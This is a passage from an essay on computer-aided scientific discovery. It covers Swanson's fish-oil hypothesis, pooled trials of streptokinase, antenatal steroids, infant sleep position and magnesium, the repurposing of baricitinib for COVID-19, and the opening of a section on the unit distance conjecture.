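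Gordon and Dumais then tried a statistical method that places terms close together if they tend to occur in similar records. They gave it 809 records about blood viscosity, which is already half of the solution. Among the terms closest to Raynaud's, fish oil ranked 1,961st and EPA ranked 1,016th. EPA rose to fifth after they removed, by hand, everything that could not be a cause or treatment and anything that earlier papers had mentioned in connection with Raynaud's. When they used a broad sample of 18,499 medical records instead, the list consisted largely of heart and blood-pressure drugs and included neither fish oil nor EPA.

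Wren ranked candidates by the number of terms each shared with the disease, and separately by mutual information, which gives more weight to terms that occur together more often than chance would predict. Mutual information was meant to favour specific links over vague ones, but it ranked both of Swanson's answers lower than the count of shared terms did.

| Test | Starting point | Answer sought | Rank |
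|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and Dumais | Raynaud's and blood viscosity | Fish oil | 1,961 |
| Gordon and Dumais | Raynaud's and blood viscosity | EPA | 1,016 |
| Wren, shared terms | Raynaud's | Fish oil | 1,025 |
| Wren, mutual information | Raynaud's | Fish oil | 1,512 |
| Wren, shared terms | Migraine | Magnesium | 166 |
| Wren, mutual information | Migraine | Magnesium | 458 |
| *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery*, all filters | Migraine | Magnesium | 1 |

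Identifying one of Wren's 112,805 terms takes 16.8 bits of information. Ranking fish oil 1,025th provides about 6.8 of those bits, so a reader would still have about a thousand candidates to consider. Wren's records also ran to 2003, so they included papers that Swanson's discovery had inspired.

Later programs did better partly because their developers gave them more information. In *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications* (2013), Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues used statements extracted from papers, such as "EPA reduces blood viscosity", instead of individual words. They combined these with structured background knowledge to recover the intermediate links that Swanson had found by hand. They described the process as semi-automatic, and the hypothesis was already 27 years old. A later graph-based method reproduced eight of nine known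 discoveries, but it searched for paths between two concepts that the user supplied. In one test in *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* (2015), the researchers likewise entered both Raynaud's and fish oil at the start.

A closed search like this can show that a program is good at explaining a suspected link, but it gives little evidence of whether the program would have suspected fish oil.

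### How much the record supports

Critics of the field can fairly point out that no systematic procedure produced the original discovery. Garfield's essay describes an orderly search from Raynaud's to blood to fish oil, but Swanson said his trial-and-error strategy came later. Wren went further and wrote that Swanson had not used open search for either Raynaud's or migraine. Arrowsmith also came later, although some accounts, including Wren's, credit it with the Raynaud's discovery.

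If Swanson noticed the connection because he happened to read about fish oil and Raynaud's, the link is no less real, and his rule of guessing first and discarding later doesn't depend on where the guesses come from. But his procedure then deserves less credit for the discovery. The case would show that such connections exist, and we would need evidence from other cases to know whether anyone can find them on purpose.

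Most of the field's tests do not provide that evidence, because developers kept using the same examples. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) found that developers almost always evaluated a new system by having it reproduce Swanson's early findings, because researchers had confirmed some of them and the field had no other agreed standard. The 2015 method was still tested on them. A developer who knows that the answer is magnesium can adjust the filters until magnesium comes first, even without meaning to. Bekhuis suggested testing systems on other known discoveries and searching only the papers published before each one. This hidden-future test at least provides more than two answers to check against.

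False links are an even bigger problem, and Swanson and Smalheiser ran into it themselves. Some studies had suggested that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, might protect people against Alzheimer's disease. They found an indirect connection suggesting that the drug might instead worsen patients' thinking. Both effects were plausible, and reading more papers could not show which was larger.

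They also proposed explanations for reports that women who took oestrogen were less likely to develop Alzheimer's, including its action as an antioxidant. In 2003 the Women's Health Initiative Memory Study, a large randomised trial, found that oestrogen combined with progestin increased the risk of dementia in women aged 65 and over. The antioxidant effect may be real, but it was a poor guide to patients' outcomes, and the earlier association it seemed to explain was probably misleading.

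Few of the field's predictions have reached patients. Swanson and Smalheiser listed seven examples in 1996, two of which had support from clinical studies. A third, that oral arginine might raise the level of a growth-related hormone, had led medical researchers to propose a trial. The other four were suggestions for further work. Bekhuis describes a later system that proposed thalidomide for chronic hepatitis C, acute pancreatitis and two other diseases, none of which became an approved use. The Scientist's *Program Uncovers Hidden Connections in the Literature* reported that information scientists praised Swanson's approach but biomedical researchers were slow to adopt it. The most notable success since then is baricitinib, an arthritis drug that became a treatment for COVID-19.

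A prediction that hasn't been tested may still be correct. Trials are expensive, and few companies will pay for one on a cheap supplement that they can't patent. But without more tests, nobody knows the method's success rate. To work it out, someone would need to list all the predictions and test each one, or at least a random sample.

### What language models change

Language models avoid some of the older programs' problems. Gordon and Dumais's method treated "fish oil" and "eicosapentaenoic acid" as separate terms and ranked them nearly a thousand places apart, but a language model can recognise that fish oil contains eicosapentaenoic acid. A list of shared title words also doesn't show whether fish oil raises or lowers blood viscosity. A model can usually extract that from the abstract, and can discard chains whose effects would make the disease worse. Developers also don't need to write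 a list of 5,000 words for the model to ignore.

Models can also learn from recombinations that people have already made. A language model collected examples of these for the CHIMERA database, and another model was then trained on them to suggest new combinations.

Swanson's examples are no longer useful for testing these systems, however. Any large model of 2025 or 2026 has almost certainly been trained on text that describes the fish-oil hypothesis, the Albany trial and decades of attempts to rediscover the link. If it suggests fish oil as a dietary treatment for Raynaud's, it may only be repeating that text. Restricting the search to papers from before 1986 doesn't solve this, because the answer is still in the model's training data. A fair test needs either a model trained only on text from before the discovery, or a new prediction that somebody then checks in the laboratory or in patients.

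## Clot-dissolving drugs, premature birth and cot death: answers in studies nobody had pooled

Linking, the method behind the fish-oil hypothesis, produces a guess that researchers still have to test in patients. Pooling combines results from patients they have already studied, so in principle it can change medical practice without another trial.

In at least three well-known cases, doctors kept giving poor treatment or advice for years after the published studies had provided evidence against it. In a fourth case, pooling the studies gave a result that looked conclusive but was wrong.

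### How pooling works

A trial gives an estimate of a treatment's effect and a standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate. Medical researchers often express the effect as an odds ratio. If 20 of 100 untreated patients die, the odds of death are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A treatment with an odds ratio of 0.74 multiplies those odds by 0.74, giving 0.185, which means about 16 deaths instead of 20. Statisticians use the natural logarithm of the ratio, which is zero if the treatment does nothing and negative if it saves lives. The logarithm of 0.74 is about −0.3.

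Suppose a trial finds a log odds ratio of −0.3 with a standard error of 0.2. The estimate is 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5 standard errors from zero (z = 1.5). Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance one time in 20 if the treatment had no effect. This trial is therefore inconclusive.

To pool trials, a statistician weights each estimate by one divided by its squared standard error, here 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25. The pooled standard error is one divided by the square root of the total weight. Two identical trials have a total weight of 50, which gives a pooled standard error of 0.141, so z rises to 2.1 and passes the threshold.

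This fixed-effect method assumes that all trials measure the same true effect. A random-effects method lets the true effect vary from trial to trial. It adds an estimate of that variation to every squared error, which reduces the extra weight given to large trials. The two methods give similar results when the trials agree.

### Streptokinase after a heart attack

Most heart attacks happen when a clot blocks an artery that supplies the heart, and streptokinase dissolves clots. *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (Lau, Antman and colleagues, 1992) pooled 33 trials of the drug from 1959 to 1988, recalculating the result after each new trial. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the pooled odds of death were 26% lower with streptokinase (odds ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.92).

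Researchers then enrolled another 34,542 patients in 25 more trials, and the estimate hardly changed. Almost 29,000 of these patients were in two very large trials, GISSI in Italy and the international ISIS-2. If about half of the later patients were in control groups, some 17,000 people went without a drug that the earlier evidence already supported.

Medical textbooks were no quicker. Antman and colleagues (1992), in *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials*, compared pooled results with the advice in textbooks and review articles. They found that experts often left out important advances or recommended them late, and that some still recommended treatments that did not improve survival or might be harmful. According to Egger and Davey Smith (1995), in *Misleading meta-analysis*, the streptokinase result had passed a much stricter threshold (p < 0.001) by 1977,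 but experts did not widely recommend clot-dissolving drugs until ten years later.

*Effect of intravenous streptokinase on acute myocardial infarction* (Stampfer, Goldhaber and colleagues, 1982), published in a leading medical journal, pooled the earlier trials before either of the very large trials began. In 1985 the ISIS-2 investigators published a larger review and wrote that no plausible bias could explain the benefit. They ran ISIS-2 anyway, at a time when many doctors distrusted meta-analysis. After 1973, about nine years passed before anybody pooled the trials, and about five more before most doctors accepted the result.

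In *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*, Boesen and Gluud (2024) argue that the doctors were right to want more evidence. Some of the early trials compared streptokinase with heparin, others with glucose, a placebo or nothing, and they counted deaths over periods from three weeks to six months. Many were unblinded or had uncertain randomisation. When Boesen and Gluud kept only the trials with placebo or untreated controls, the benefit was not statistically significant until GISSI had finished.

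The early answer was nevertheless accurate. ISIS-2 found that streptokinase alone cut the odds of death from vascular causes by 25%, and the 1973 figure for all deaths was 26%. But nobody in 1973 could have known that the flaws in those trials would matter little.

### Steroids before premature birth

Premature babies often die because their lungs are not ready to inflate. In the 1960s the New Zealand obstetrician Graham Liggins noticed that lambs born early could breathe if they had received a steroid before birth. He and his colleague Ross Howie began a randomised trial in women in 1969 (Harding and Crowther, 2019, *A history*). Their first report, which *The Lancet* had rejected for lacking general interest, came out in 1972 and showed that deaths soon after birth fell from 15% to 3%.

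Patricia Crowley, an Irish obstetrician, pooled four trials of prenatal steroids in 1981. By 1989 there were 12 trials, and together they showed that steroids roughly halved the babies' risk of death. Most eligible women in Australia and New Zealand were already getting the treatment in the 1980s, but in Britain and the United States only 10 to 20% were getting it in the early 1990s. That share rose after official bodies endorsed the treatment. *Prenatal Corticosteroids for Reducing Morbidity and Mortality after Preterm Birth* (Reynolds and Tansey, 2005) dates the change in Britain to guidelines that the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists issued in 1992.

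Cochrane, an international organisation that prepares systematic reviews, made the case famous through its logo. Cochrane's *Featured Review* explains that the logo shows how the pooled trials would have looked in 1982. Iain Chalmers, Cochrane's founder, said that "tens of thousands of babies had suffered and died unnecessarily" because nobody had assembled the evidence, but Crowley had assembled much of it by 1981, so the longer delay came afterwards. Harding and Crowther attribute part of that delay to worries about long-term safety, which were reasonable at the time. Researchers later traced 534 of the babies from the original trial at about age 30 and found no important harm.

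The estimated benefit has shrunk as trials have accumulated. Doyle (2022), in *Antenatal corticosteroids and outcomes into adulthood*, reports a 23% reduction in newborn deaths, from 19 studies of 6,961 infants. Better care for premature babies may explain some of the decline, but early trials also tend to overestimate benefits.

A pooled answer can also fail when people apply it outside the conditions of the trials. Around 2012, international bodies called for rapid expansion of steroid treatment worldwide. Chalmers later drew attention to a large trial of a programme to promote steroids in low- and middle-income countries. The trial found 3.5 extra newborn deaths for every 1,000 women exposed to the programme. Fiona Stewart, who worked on the 2020 Cochrane review, says a likely explanation is that health workers often misjudged how far along a pregnancy was and gave steroids to women who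 should not have had them. Later trials in poorer countries showed that the drugs save premature babies there when staff use them correctly.

### Babies sleeping on their fronts

From the mid-1950s, many childcare books advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended back sleeping in the 1955 edition of his bestselling guide but switched to front sleeping in 1956, arguing that babies on their backs were more likely to choke on vomit. Front sleeping turned out to be a major cause of sudden infant death syndrome, or cot death.

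Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, collected 40 studies that compared babies who had died with healthy babies. Two of these studies, from London and Northern Ireland, were available by 1970. When their results were pooled, the odds of cot death were 2.93 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs (confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). None of the books they surveyed recommended front sleeping after 1988, and Britain's "Back to Sleep" campaign began in 1991.

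To estimate how many deaths the bad advice caused, Gilbert and colleagues assumed that without it the death rate in England and Wales would have been the same as it was just after the campaign. This gave about 11,000 extra deaths between 1974 and 1991. They put the number in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia at 50,000 or more. In these estimates they attributed the whole fall in deaths to the change in advice. They also counted all the extra deaths since 1974 as avoidable, although even a convincing review in 1970 would have taken time to change what parents did.

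The 1970 date is also optimistic, because the London study's figures for each sleeping position did not appear until 1972, and then only as a histogram. Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026) quotes the study as reporting in 1965 that babies who died were less likely to have been on their backs, so a careful reader in 1970 could have seen the direction of the effect. But that reader could not have done the calculation that Gilbert and colleagues did, using exact numbers they got from the study's author.

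Other researchers collected data on sleeping position during the 1970s but did not publish them until 1986 or later. When Gilbert and colleagues compared sleeping on the front with all other positions, a comparison for which more studies had data, the difference became significant only in 1986. So for much of the period, some of the evidence was unpublished and could not be pooled from the literature.

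All 40 studies were observational, because nobody had randomly assigned babies to sleeping positions, and this caused a bias that pooling could not remove. When experts recommended front sleeping, the families who followed their advice tended to have babies at lower risk anyway, which made front sleeping look safer than it was. After the advice changed, the bias made it look more dangerous than it was. The pooled odds ratio was 2.95 in studies from before the change and 6.91 in later ones. The most convincing evidence came from the campaigns against front sleeping, when cot deaths fell by 50 to 70% in many countries as parents stopped using the position.

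| Question | When the evidence was sufficient | First overview | When advice or practice changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streptokinase | 1973 (Lau and colleagues) or 1985 (Boesen and Gluud) | 1982 | About 1987 |
| Antenatal steroids | By 1981 | 1981 | Early to mid-1990s in Britain and the US |
| Front sleeping | 1970 at the earliest | 1988 | 1991 in Britain |

Pooling the studies as soon as possible would have saved up to nine years for streptokinase and perhaps 18 for sleeping position, but hardly any time for steroids. None of the three cases required much of a search for ideas, because the treatment or position either helped, harmed or made no difference. Choosing the right answer therefore took at most log2(3), or about 1.6 bits. The work was in finding the studies and then persuading people.

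### Magnesium, where pooling gave the wrong answer

Doctors had good reasons to try magnesium after a heart attack, because it widens arteries, makes dangerous heart rhythms less likely and stops platelets from clumping. In seven small trials done by 1990, 25 of 657 patients on magnesium died, compared with 53 of 644 controls. Egger and Davey Smith point out that the pooled result was already significant at p < 0.001, with about half as many trials as streptokinase had needed. LIMIT-2, a trial of 2,316 patients, also found fewer deaths, and in 1993 an updated meta-analysis led to calls for hospitals to adopt the treatment without delay.

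The ISIS-4 trial, published in 1995, found no benefit from magnesium. It had enrolled 58,050 patients, many times more than all the earlier magnesium trials combined.

The argument continued after ISIS-4 was added to the pool, because the result now depended on the statistical method. *Intravenous magnesium for acute myocardial infarction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 26 trials with 73,363 patients. The fixed-effect odds ratio for death was 0.99, or no effect. The random-effects odds ratio was 0.66 (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.82), which looks like a large and well-established benefit.

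The gap comes from how the two methods weight trials. If a small trial has a standard error of 0.5 and a huge one has a standard error of 0.03, the fixed-effect method gives the huge trial 278 times the weight. If the true effect varies between trials with a standard deviation of 0.3, the random-effects method adds 0.09 to both squared standard errors. The ratio then drops below four, so a handful of small trials can outweigh the huge one.

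Supporters of magnesium argued that ISIS-4 had given it too late, at too high a dose, or to too many patients who were also getting clot-dissolving drugs. Li and colleagues found no significant benefit even in patients who reached hospital within six hours. A later large trial, MAGIC, gave magnesium early to high-risk patients and also found no benefit. The objection about dose is harder to dismiss, since the trials that used less than 75 millimoles had a pooled odds ratio of 0.59, compared with 1.04 for those that used more. But the idea that low doses work came partly from the same small trials, so those trials can't also confirm it. Li and colleagues thought it implausible that a drug would work at low doses and stop working at slightly higher ones.

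Publication bias is the more likely explanation. Cochrane's *Intravenous magnesium for acute myocardial infarction*, a summary of the same review, says that some trials went unpublished after producing unfavourable results.

Suppose a drug does nothing, 40 groups each run a small trial in which the log odds ratio has a standard error of 0.5, and only the 20 or so groups with favourable results publish. Their average log odds ratio will be about −0.4, which is an odds ratio of 0.67. The pooled standard error will be 0.11, so z is about 3.6. The evidence for a worthless drug then looks strong, because pooling reduces the random error but not the bias. If trials the size of ISIS-4 were published just as selectively, the bias would be only about −0.02.

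### Guarding against false answers

Reviewers can use this difference between small and large trials to look for missing studies. A funnel plot shows each trial's estimated effect against its size. Small trials should scatter widely on both sides of the large ones, and a gap on the unfavourable side suggests that some are missing. The plot for magnesium has such a gap. Small trials can differ from large ones for other reasons, such as sicker patients, so a lopsided plot does not prove that studies are missing.

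Testing the pooled results again after each new trial also raises the risk of a false positive. If a drug does nothing and somebody pools the results after each of ten equally large trials, the chance that the total crosses the usual threshold for significance (z = 1.96) at least once is about 19%, instead of the 5% for a single test. The usual remedy, adapted from the rules for stopping a single trial early, is to calculate how many patients a conclusive answer needs and require a much stronger result while the total is far below that number.

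Boesen and Gluud estimated that streptokinase needed 8,597 patients. The 1973 total was only 28% of that, and a common version of the rule would have required a z of nearly 4 instead of the 2.7 it had. By their calculation the evidence crossed the line in 1985, when GISSI and ISIS-2 had already started. (They work at the Copenhagen unit that developed this form of analysis.)

Stricter rules about which trials to include can also change the answer. Boesen and Gluud describe an analysis of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding in surgery. All 128 trials together were conclusive. The 38 at low risk of bias crossed the statistical threshold for benefit but included fewer patients than required. The two with plans registered in advance were far from conclusive.

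Another approach is to start by assuming that large benefits are rare, then revise that assumption as far as the data justify. Li and colleagues report that an analysis of this kind found no significant effect of magnesium on deaths, with or without ISIS-4. Such an analysis could therefore have prevented the mistake before 1995.

All these safeguards would have delayed true answers as well as false ones. The 1970 result on sleeping position came from two observational studies and had a z of only about 2.3, too weak to meet any strict rule. But putting a baby on its back takes no extra money or effort, and the evidence for the front position was no better. It makes sense to require less proof when a mistake would do little harm, and more when the treatment is an injection with side effects.

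Nobody knows how often pooling old studies would give a new and correct answer. Clarke, Brice and Chalmers (2014), in *Accumulating Research*, found 50 reports containing more than 1,500 cumulative meta-analyses, many of which showed a stable answer before researchers started further trials. But they did not set out to measure how common this is, and people are more likely to publish striking examples than dull ones. They also describe 16 small trials of steroids for head injury, run over 23 years, which even when pooled could not show whether the drugs helped or harmed. A very large trial then found that the drugs increased deaths.

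### What automation can speed up

Reviewers spend most of their time finding and reading studies. A computer can then pool the results almost instantly. Gilbert and colleagues went through 2,897 abstracts and 206 full papers to find their 40 studies. Li and colleagues searched Chinese journals by hand and had to set aside five trials in other languages until somebody could translate them. Language models can do much of this reading, in many languages, and can repeat it whenever a new trial appears. That would mainly shorten the wait for somebody to pool the studies, which was long for streptokinase and very short for steroids.

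Updating a review more often also means repeating the statistical test more often, so an automated review needs the stricter thresholds more than one that people update occasionally. A model that reads only published papers can't find the unpublished magnesium trials, or the sleeping-position data that researchers did not share for a decade.

A hidden-future test of an automated review would give the program only the small trials published before a certain date, record how confident it is in the pooled answer, and compare that with the result of the large trial that followed. This would be more informative than the obvious test, which compares the automated review with a human one by counting how many of the same trials it finds and how many numbers it copies correctly. Such a count is a useful test of clerical accuracy, but a program that perfectly reproduced the 1993 review of magnesium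 would have scored 100% and recommended a treatment that doesn't work.

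## Baricitinib for COVID-19: a drug found by searching a database of known relations

In January 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery company in London, searched a database of medical findings for an existing drug that might treat the new coronavirus. Within about 48 hours they chose baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis. *Baricitinib as potential treatment for 2019-nCoV acute respiratory disease* (Richardson, Griffin and colleagues, 2020) proposed the drug in *The Lancet* on 4 February. Large randomised trials later found that it reduces deaths among patients hospitalised with COVID-19.

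Drug repurposing, or finding a new use for an existing drug, is attractive in an epidemic because doctors already know the drug's usual dose and side effects, so a trial can start quickly. BenevolentAI's proposal of baricitinib counts as recombination because the company made no new measurements. It was also a real prediction, unlike the many computer rediscoveries of the fish-oil link.

### What the database held

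BenevolentAI's database was a knowledge graph, which stores facts as a network. Each node is a drug, protein, biological process or disease, and each link is a relation between two nodes, such as "inhibits" or "activates". Swanson's A-B-C chains are short paths through such a network.

The graph combined dozens of databases with relations that software had extracted from scientific papers. Smith, Oechsle and colleagues (2021) report in *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* that nearly 20% of the relations came from papers alone. The graph contained little about coronaviruses, so the researchers ran the software on recent papers about them, which added about 40,000 relations.

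Some of the facts that pointed to baricitinib were several years old. According to *Recent progress in discovery of novel AAK1 inhibitors*, the finding that baricitinib strongly inhibits a protein called AAK1 dates to 2016. AAK1 helps regulate endocytosis, in which a cell folds its membrane around something outside and pulls it in. Most viruses enter cells this way. By 2017, other researchers had shown that two cancer drugs that inhibit AAK1 also reduce viral infection.

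The last facts needed for the discovery appeared in late January 2020, when researchers identified the protein that the new virus probably attaches to and doctors in Wuhan reported that their patients had high levels of cytokines, the immune system's signalling proteins. These facts were combined less than two weeks later.

### From 556 proteins to one drug

The researchers searched the graph for the human proteins most closely associated with the virus and found 556. They displayed these as a network and grouped them into clusters with an algorithm. They then kept the 250 that papers most often mention alongside viral entry. Among these they noticed a small cluster around AAK1 and clathrin, a protein that coats the membrane during endocytosis. This suggested that a drug might keep the virus out of cells by blocking endocytosis.

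They added more proteins connected with endocytosis, and then others connected with inflammation, because an overactive immune response was damaging patients' lungs. The final network had 657 proteins, including 31 in an endocytosis cluster and 75 in a cytokine cluster. In their last query, they searched for approved drugs that inhibit proteins in both clusters and found 16.

Nine of the 16 drugs bound AAK1 and related proteins too weakly to matter at normal doses. For the other seven, the researchers asked whether a normal dose would put enough of the drug into the blood to inhibit AAK1. Nobody had measured how well these drugs inhibit AAK1 inside living cells, so they estimated it from data on each drug's main target. Baricitinib needs about twice the concentration to inhibit its main target in cells as it does in a test with purified protein. The researchers assumed the same ratio for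 AAK1, so 17 nanomolar (nM) with purified protein became an estimated 34 nM in cells.

The figures in the table come from *COVID-19: combining antiviral and anti-inflammatory treatments* (Stebbing, Phelan and colleagues, 2020), which compares the three best candidates.

| Drug | Needed to inhibit purified AAK1 (nM) | Estimate for AAK1 in cells (nM) | Peak free drug in blood (nM) |
|---|---|---|---|
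| Baricitinib | 17 | 34 | 103 |
| Ruxolitinib | 100 | 700 | 117 |
| Fedratinib | 32 | 960 | 170 |

Only baricitinib reaches its required concentration. But the 103 nM peak is for a daily dose of 10 mg, and the later trials used 4 mg. If the concentration falls in proportion to the dose, 4 mg gives a peak of about 41 nM, which is barely enough.

People made most of the important choices. They wrote the queries, recognised that the endocytosis cluster might matter, decided to consider inflammation as well, and assessed the doses. A list ranked only by how tightly each drug binds AAK1 would have put the cancer drug sunitinib first. Smith and colleagues, who worked for BenevolentAI, concede that the process was not "instant, or push-button".

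The company's accounts also differ about the order of events. The *Lancet* letter starts from 378 AAK1 inhibitors in the graph, describes six drugs with high affinity, and mentions reduced inflammation as a further benefit of baricitinib. The second letter, published on 27 February, presents the search for drugs with both antiviral and anti-inflammatory effects as a follow-up. The 2021 account describes a single search for both effects from the start, which probably simplifies what happened.

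### Three large trials

All three trials enrolled hospital patients and assigned them to treatment at random.

| Trial | Patients | Treatment in both groups | Deaths by day 28, baricitinib vs control | Ratio of death rates (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | 1,033 | Remdesivir | 5.1% vs 7.8% | 0.65 (0.39 to 1.09) |
| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | Usual care | 8.1% vs 13.1% | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.78) |
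| RECOVERY | 8,156 | Usual care | 12% vs 14% | 0.87 (0.77 to 0.99) |

In ACTT-2, a trial sponsored by the US government, all patients received the antiviral drug remdesivir plus either baricitinib or a placebo. The median time to recovery was seven days with baricitinib and eight with the placebo. The difference was much larger among patients who needed high-flow oxygen or a ventilation mask, who recovered in a median of 10 days instead of 18. Smith and colleagues describe a 35% reduction in deaths, but the confidence interval includes zero reduction.

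COV-BARRIER, a placebo-controlled trial paid for by the drug's manufacturer, Eli Lilly, failed on its main measure. The share of patients who died or came to need more intensive breathing support was 27.8% with baricitinib and 30.5% with placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. Baricitinib patients did have fewer deaths, one fewer for every 20 patients treated, but this was a secondary measure, and a good result on one is less convincing when the main measure has failed.

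The British RECOVERY trial settled the question. Baricitinib cut the death rate by 13%, preventing roughly one death for every 60 patients treated. About 95% of the patients were already taking corticosteroids, which also reduce inflammation. The trial had no placebo, so doctors and patients knew who was taking the drug, but that is unlikely to distort a count of deaths.

*Baricitinib in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* also pools its results with those of eight earlier trials of baricitinib and similar drugs. Together, the earlier trials suggested a 43% reduction in deaths. Adding RECOVERY lowered the estimated reduction to 20%. As with magnesium after heart attacks, the smaller trials had suggested a larger benefit than the largest trial did, although here a worthwhile benefit remained.

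### Antiviral or anti-inflammatory

Baricitinib treats arthritis by inhibiting JAK1 and JAK2, proteins that relay cytokine signals inside cells. Doctors already knew that it reduced inflammation. The new idea was that it would also keep the virus out of cells by inhibiting AAK1.

Laboratory tests gave the antiviral idea some support. Stebbing, Krishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanism of baricitinib supports artificial intelligence‐predicted testing in COVID‐19 patients*, confirmed that the drug binds AAK1 tightly and found that it reduced the amount of virus in small clusters of human liver cells by 30 to 40%. However, they used concentrations of 400 and 800 nM, about four and eight times the peak in the table above. They also described four patients in Milan whose viral load fell during treatment, but there was no control group, so it might have fallen without the drug.

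Other evidence counts against it. *Two Years into the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a review, reports that baricitinib did not stop the virus from multiplying in two other widely used types of cell. In infected rhesus monkeys, it did not reduce the amount of virus in the nose, throat or lungs, but it did reduce lung inflammation. *TREM2+ and interstitial-like macrophages orchestrate airway inflammation in SARS-CoV-2 infection* describes one likely reason for the reduced inflammation, which is that the drug almost completely stopped inflammatory immune cells from moving into the air sacs of the lungs in two treated monkeys.

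The pattern of benefit also fits the anti-inflammatory explanation better than the antiviral one. In ACTT-2, half the patients had been ill for at least eight days when they joined, by which time inflammation does much of the damage. Patients who needed no oxygen showed no clear benefit, though an antiviral might be expected to help most early on. Smith and colleagues reply that severely ill patients can shed virus for up to six weeks.

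Trials of related drugs also help test whether inhibiting AAK1 mattered. Ruxolitinib and tofacitinib inhibit JAK proteins too, but ruxolitinib would need about six times its peak concentration to inhibit AAK1 in cells, and tofacitinib has no detectable effect on AAK1. Five of the nine pooled trials tested one of these two drugs. The death rate ratio was 0.80 across all nine trials and 0.81 across the four baricitinib trials, so the pooled results give no sign that inhibiting AAK1 made baricitinib more effective. The comparison is weak because the other five trials were small, and the largest ruxolitinib trial, RUXCOVID, found no benefit.

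*Efficacy and safety of baricitinib in hospitalized adults* reports that in another trial, ACTT-4, patients taking remdesivir were equally likely to survive without a ventilator whether they also took baricitinib or the steroid dexamethasone. In COV-BARRIER, where few patients took remdesivir, baricitinib helped even those already on steroids. Smith and colleagues saw this difference as a hint that baricitinib has an antiviral effect, which remdesivir might make redundant. But the results don't conflict, because ACTT-4 compared baricitinib with a steroid, whereas COV-BARRIER mostly added it to one. RECOVERY later found that baricitinib had a similar benefit with and without remdesivir.

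Baricitinib therefore probably worked mainly by reducing inflammation, so the search found a good drug partly for the wrong reason. This weakens the case for the method, because the AAK1 requirement separated baricitinib from other JAK inhibitors. If that requirement had nothing to do with how the drug helped patients, it may have excluded some equally good drugs.

The size of the achievement also depends on how many drugs were on the starting list. If five JAK inhibitors would have worked equally well, picking one of them from 4,000 approved drugs takes log2(4,000 ÷ 5), or about 9.6 bits of optimisation power. A specialist who already wanted to reduce inflammation might have started with 20 drugs, and picking one of the five from that list takes only 2 bits.

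The antiviral idea may still have been useful, because it gave doctors a reason to consider a drug that many distrusted. The limbic, a medical news site, reported that some clinicians thought an immunosuppressant was an unlikely treatment for a severe infection. Their worry was reasonable, since JAK proteins also relay signals from interferon, which helps the body fight viruses.

### How much time the search saved

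The search took two days. The first patient joined ACTT-2 on 8 May 2020, 94 days after the *Lancet* letter, and US regulators authorised emergency use on 19 November, 289 days after the letter. Full approval for COVID-19 came in May 2022. An instant search would have brought these dates forward by at most two days.

The more important question is when somebody would have tried baricitinib without the search. The letter clearly had some influence. The doctors in Milan gave patients the drug in March 2020, after the letter appeared, and the ACTT-2 paper cited the prediction.

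But other groups were already testing related drugs. Doctors in Wuhan began a small randomised trial of ruxolitinib in February 2020, so they very likely didn't need BenevolentAI's suggestion. The RUXCOVID trial started in May, the same month as ACTT-2, and the main tofacitinib trial started in September. If baricitinib would have followed a similar timetable without the search, the search brought its first large trial forward by roughly zero to four months. This estimate rests on only two comparisons, and the letter may have encouraged those trials too.

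BenevolentAI was also one of many groups making predictions. *Artificial Intelligence for COVID-19*, a systematic review, describes a search that produced 41 candidates and another that produced 40, half of them approved drugs. Smith and colleagues reported that, of the 41, steroids showed some benefit, hydroxychloroquine generally did not, and the rest had not, to their knowledge, been tested in randomised trials for COVID-19 by 2021. The *Lancet* letter mentioned that molecular modelling had suggested the HIV drugs lopinavir and ritonavir, but the RECOVERY trial later found that they did not reduce deaths. With so many lists, some were likely to include a drug that worked. BenevolentAI deserves more credit than most because it publicly recommended a single drug before the trials.

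### Repurposing since the pandemic

*Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* (2026), a critical review, still calls baricitinib, proposed in 2020, one of the clearest examples of an AI-assisted proposal that reached clinical validation. This suggests that few later proposals have got as far. The review credits AI with producing the hypothesis faster and argues that a prediction should advance only if it passes independent tests in the laboratory and in patients.

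Newer systems search far more widely. TxGNN, which a team led from Harvard published in 2024, ranks drugs for 17,080 diseases, most of which have no approved treatment. It learns patterns from a medical knowledge graph, so nobody has to choose the proteins first. When the team hid the known treatments for groups of diseases, TxGNN recovered them better than earlier methods did. This is a harder test than rediscovering fish oil, but doctors already used the hidden treatments.

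In 2025, doctors reported a long remission in a patient with a severe form of Castleman disease, a rare immune disorder, after treatment with the arthritis drug adalimumab. Software from the nonprofit Every Cure had ranked adalimumab first for that disease. The result is encouraging, but one case isn't enough to tell how often the top-ranked drug works.

BenevolentAI had less success with a drug of its own. In 2023 its eczema treatment, a new compound developed partly with the graph that had helped to find baricitinib, failed to relieve symptoms in a mid-stage trial.

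Testing a hundred predictions at once in trials the size of ACTT-2 would require 103,300 patients, and many rare diseases have only a few hundred patients worldwide. For common diseases, RECOVERY is a more efficient model. Its organisers used one network of British hospitals to test a series of treatments, and each patient could take part in several comparisons at once.

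## The unit distance conjecture: old number theory applied to a geometry problem

In May 2026, a language model at OpenAI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about points in the plane. This is a case of transfer because the proof solves a geometry problem using number theory that specialists had known since the 1960s. Other mathematicians could check the proof by reading it, so no trial was needed.

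### Erdős's question and his grid

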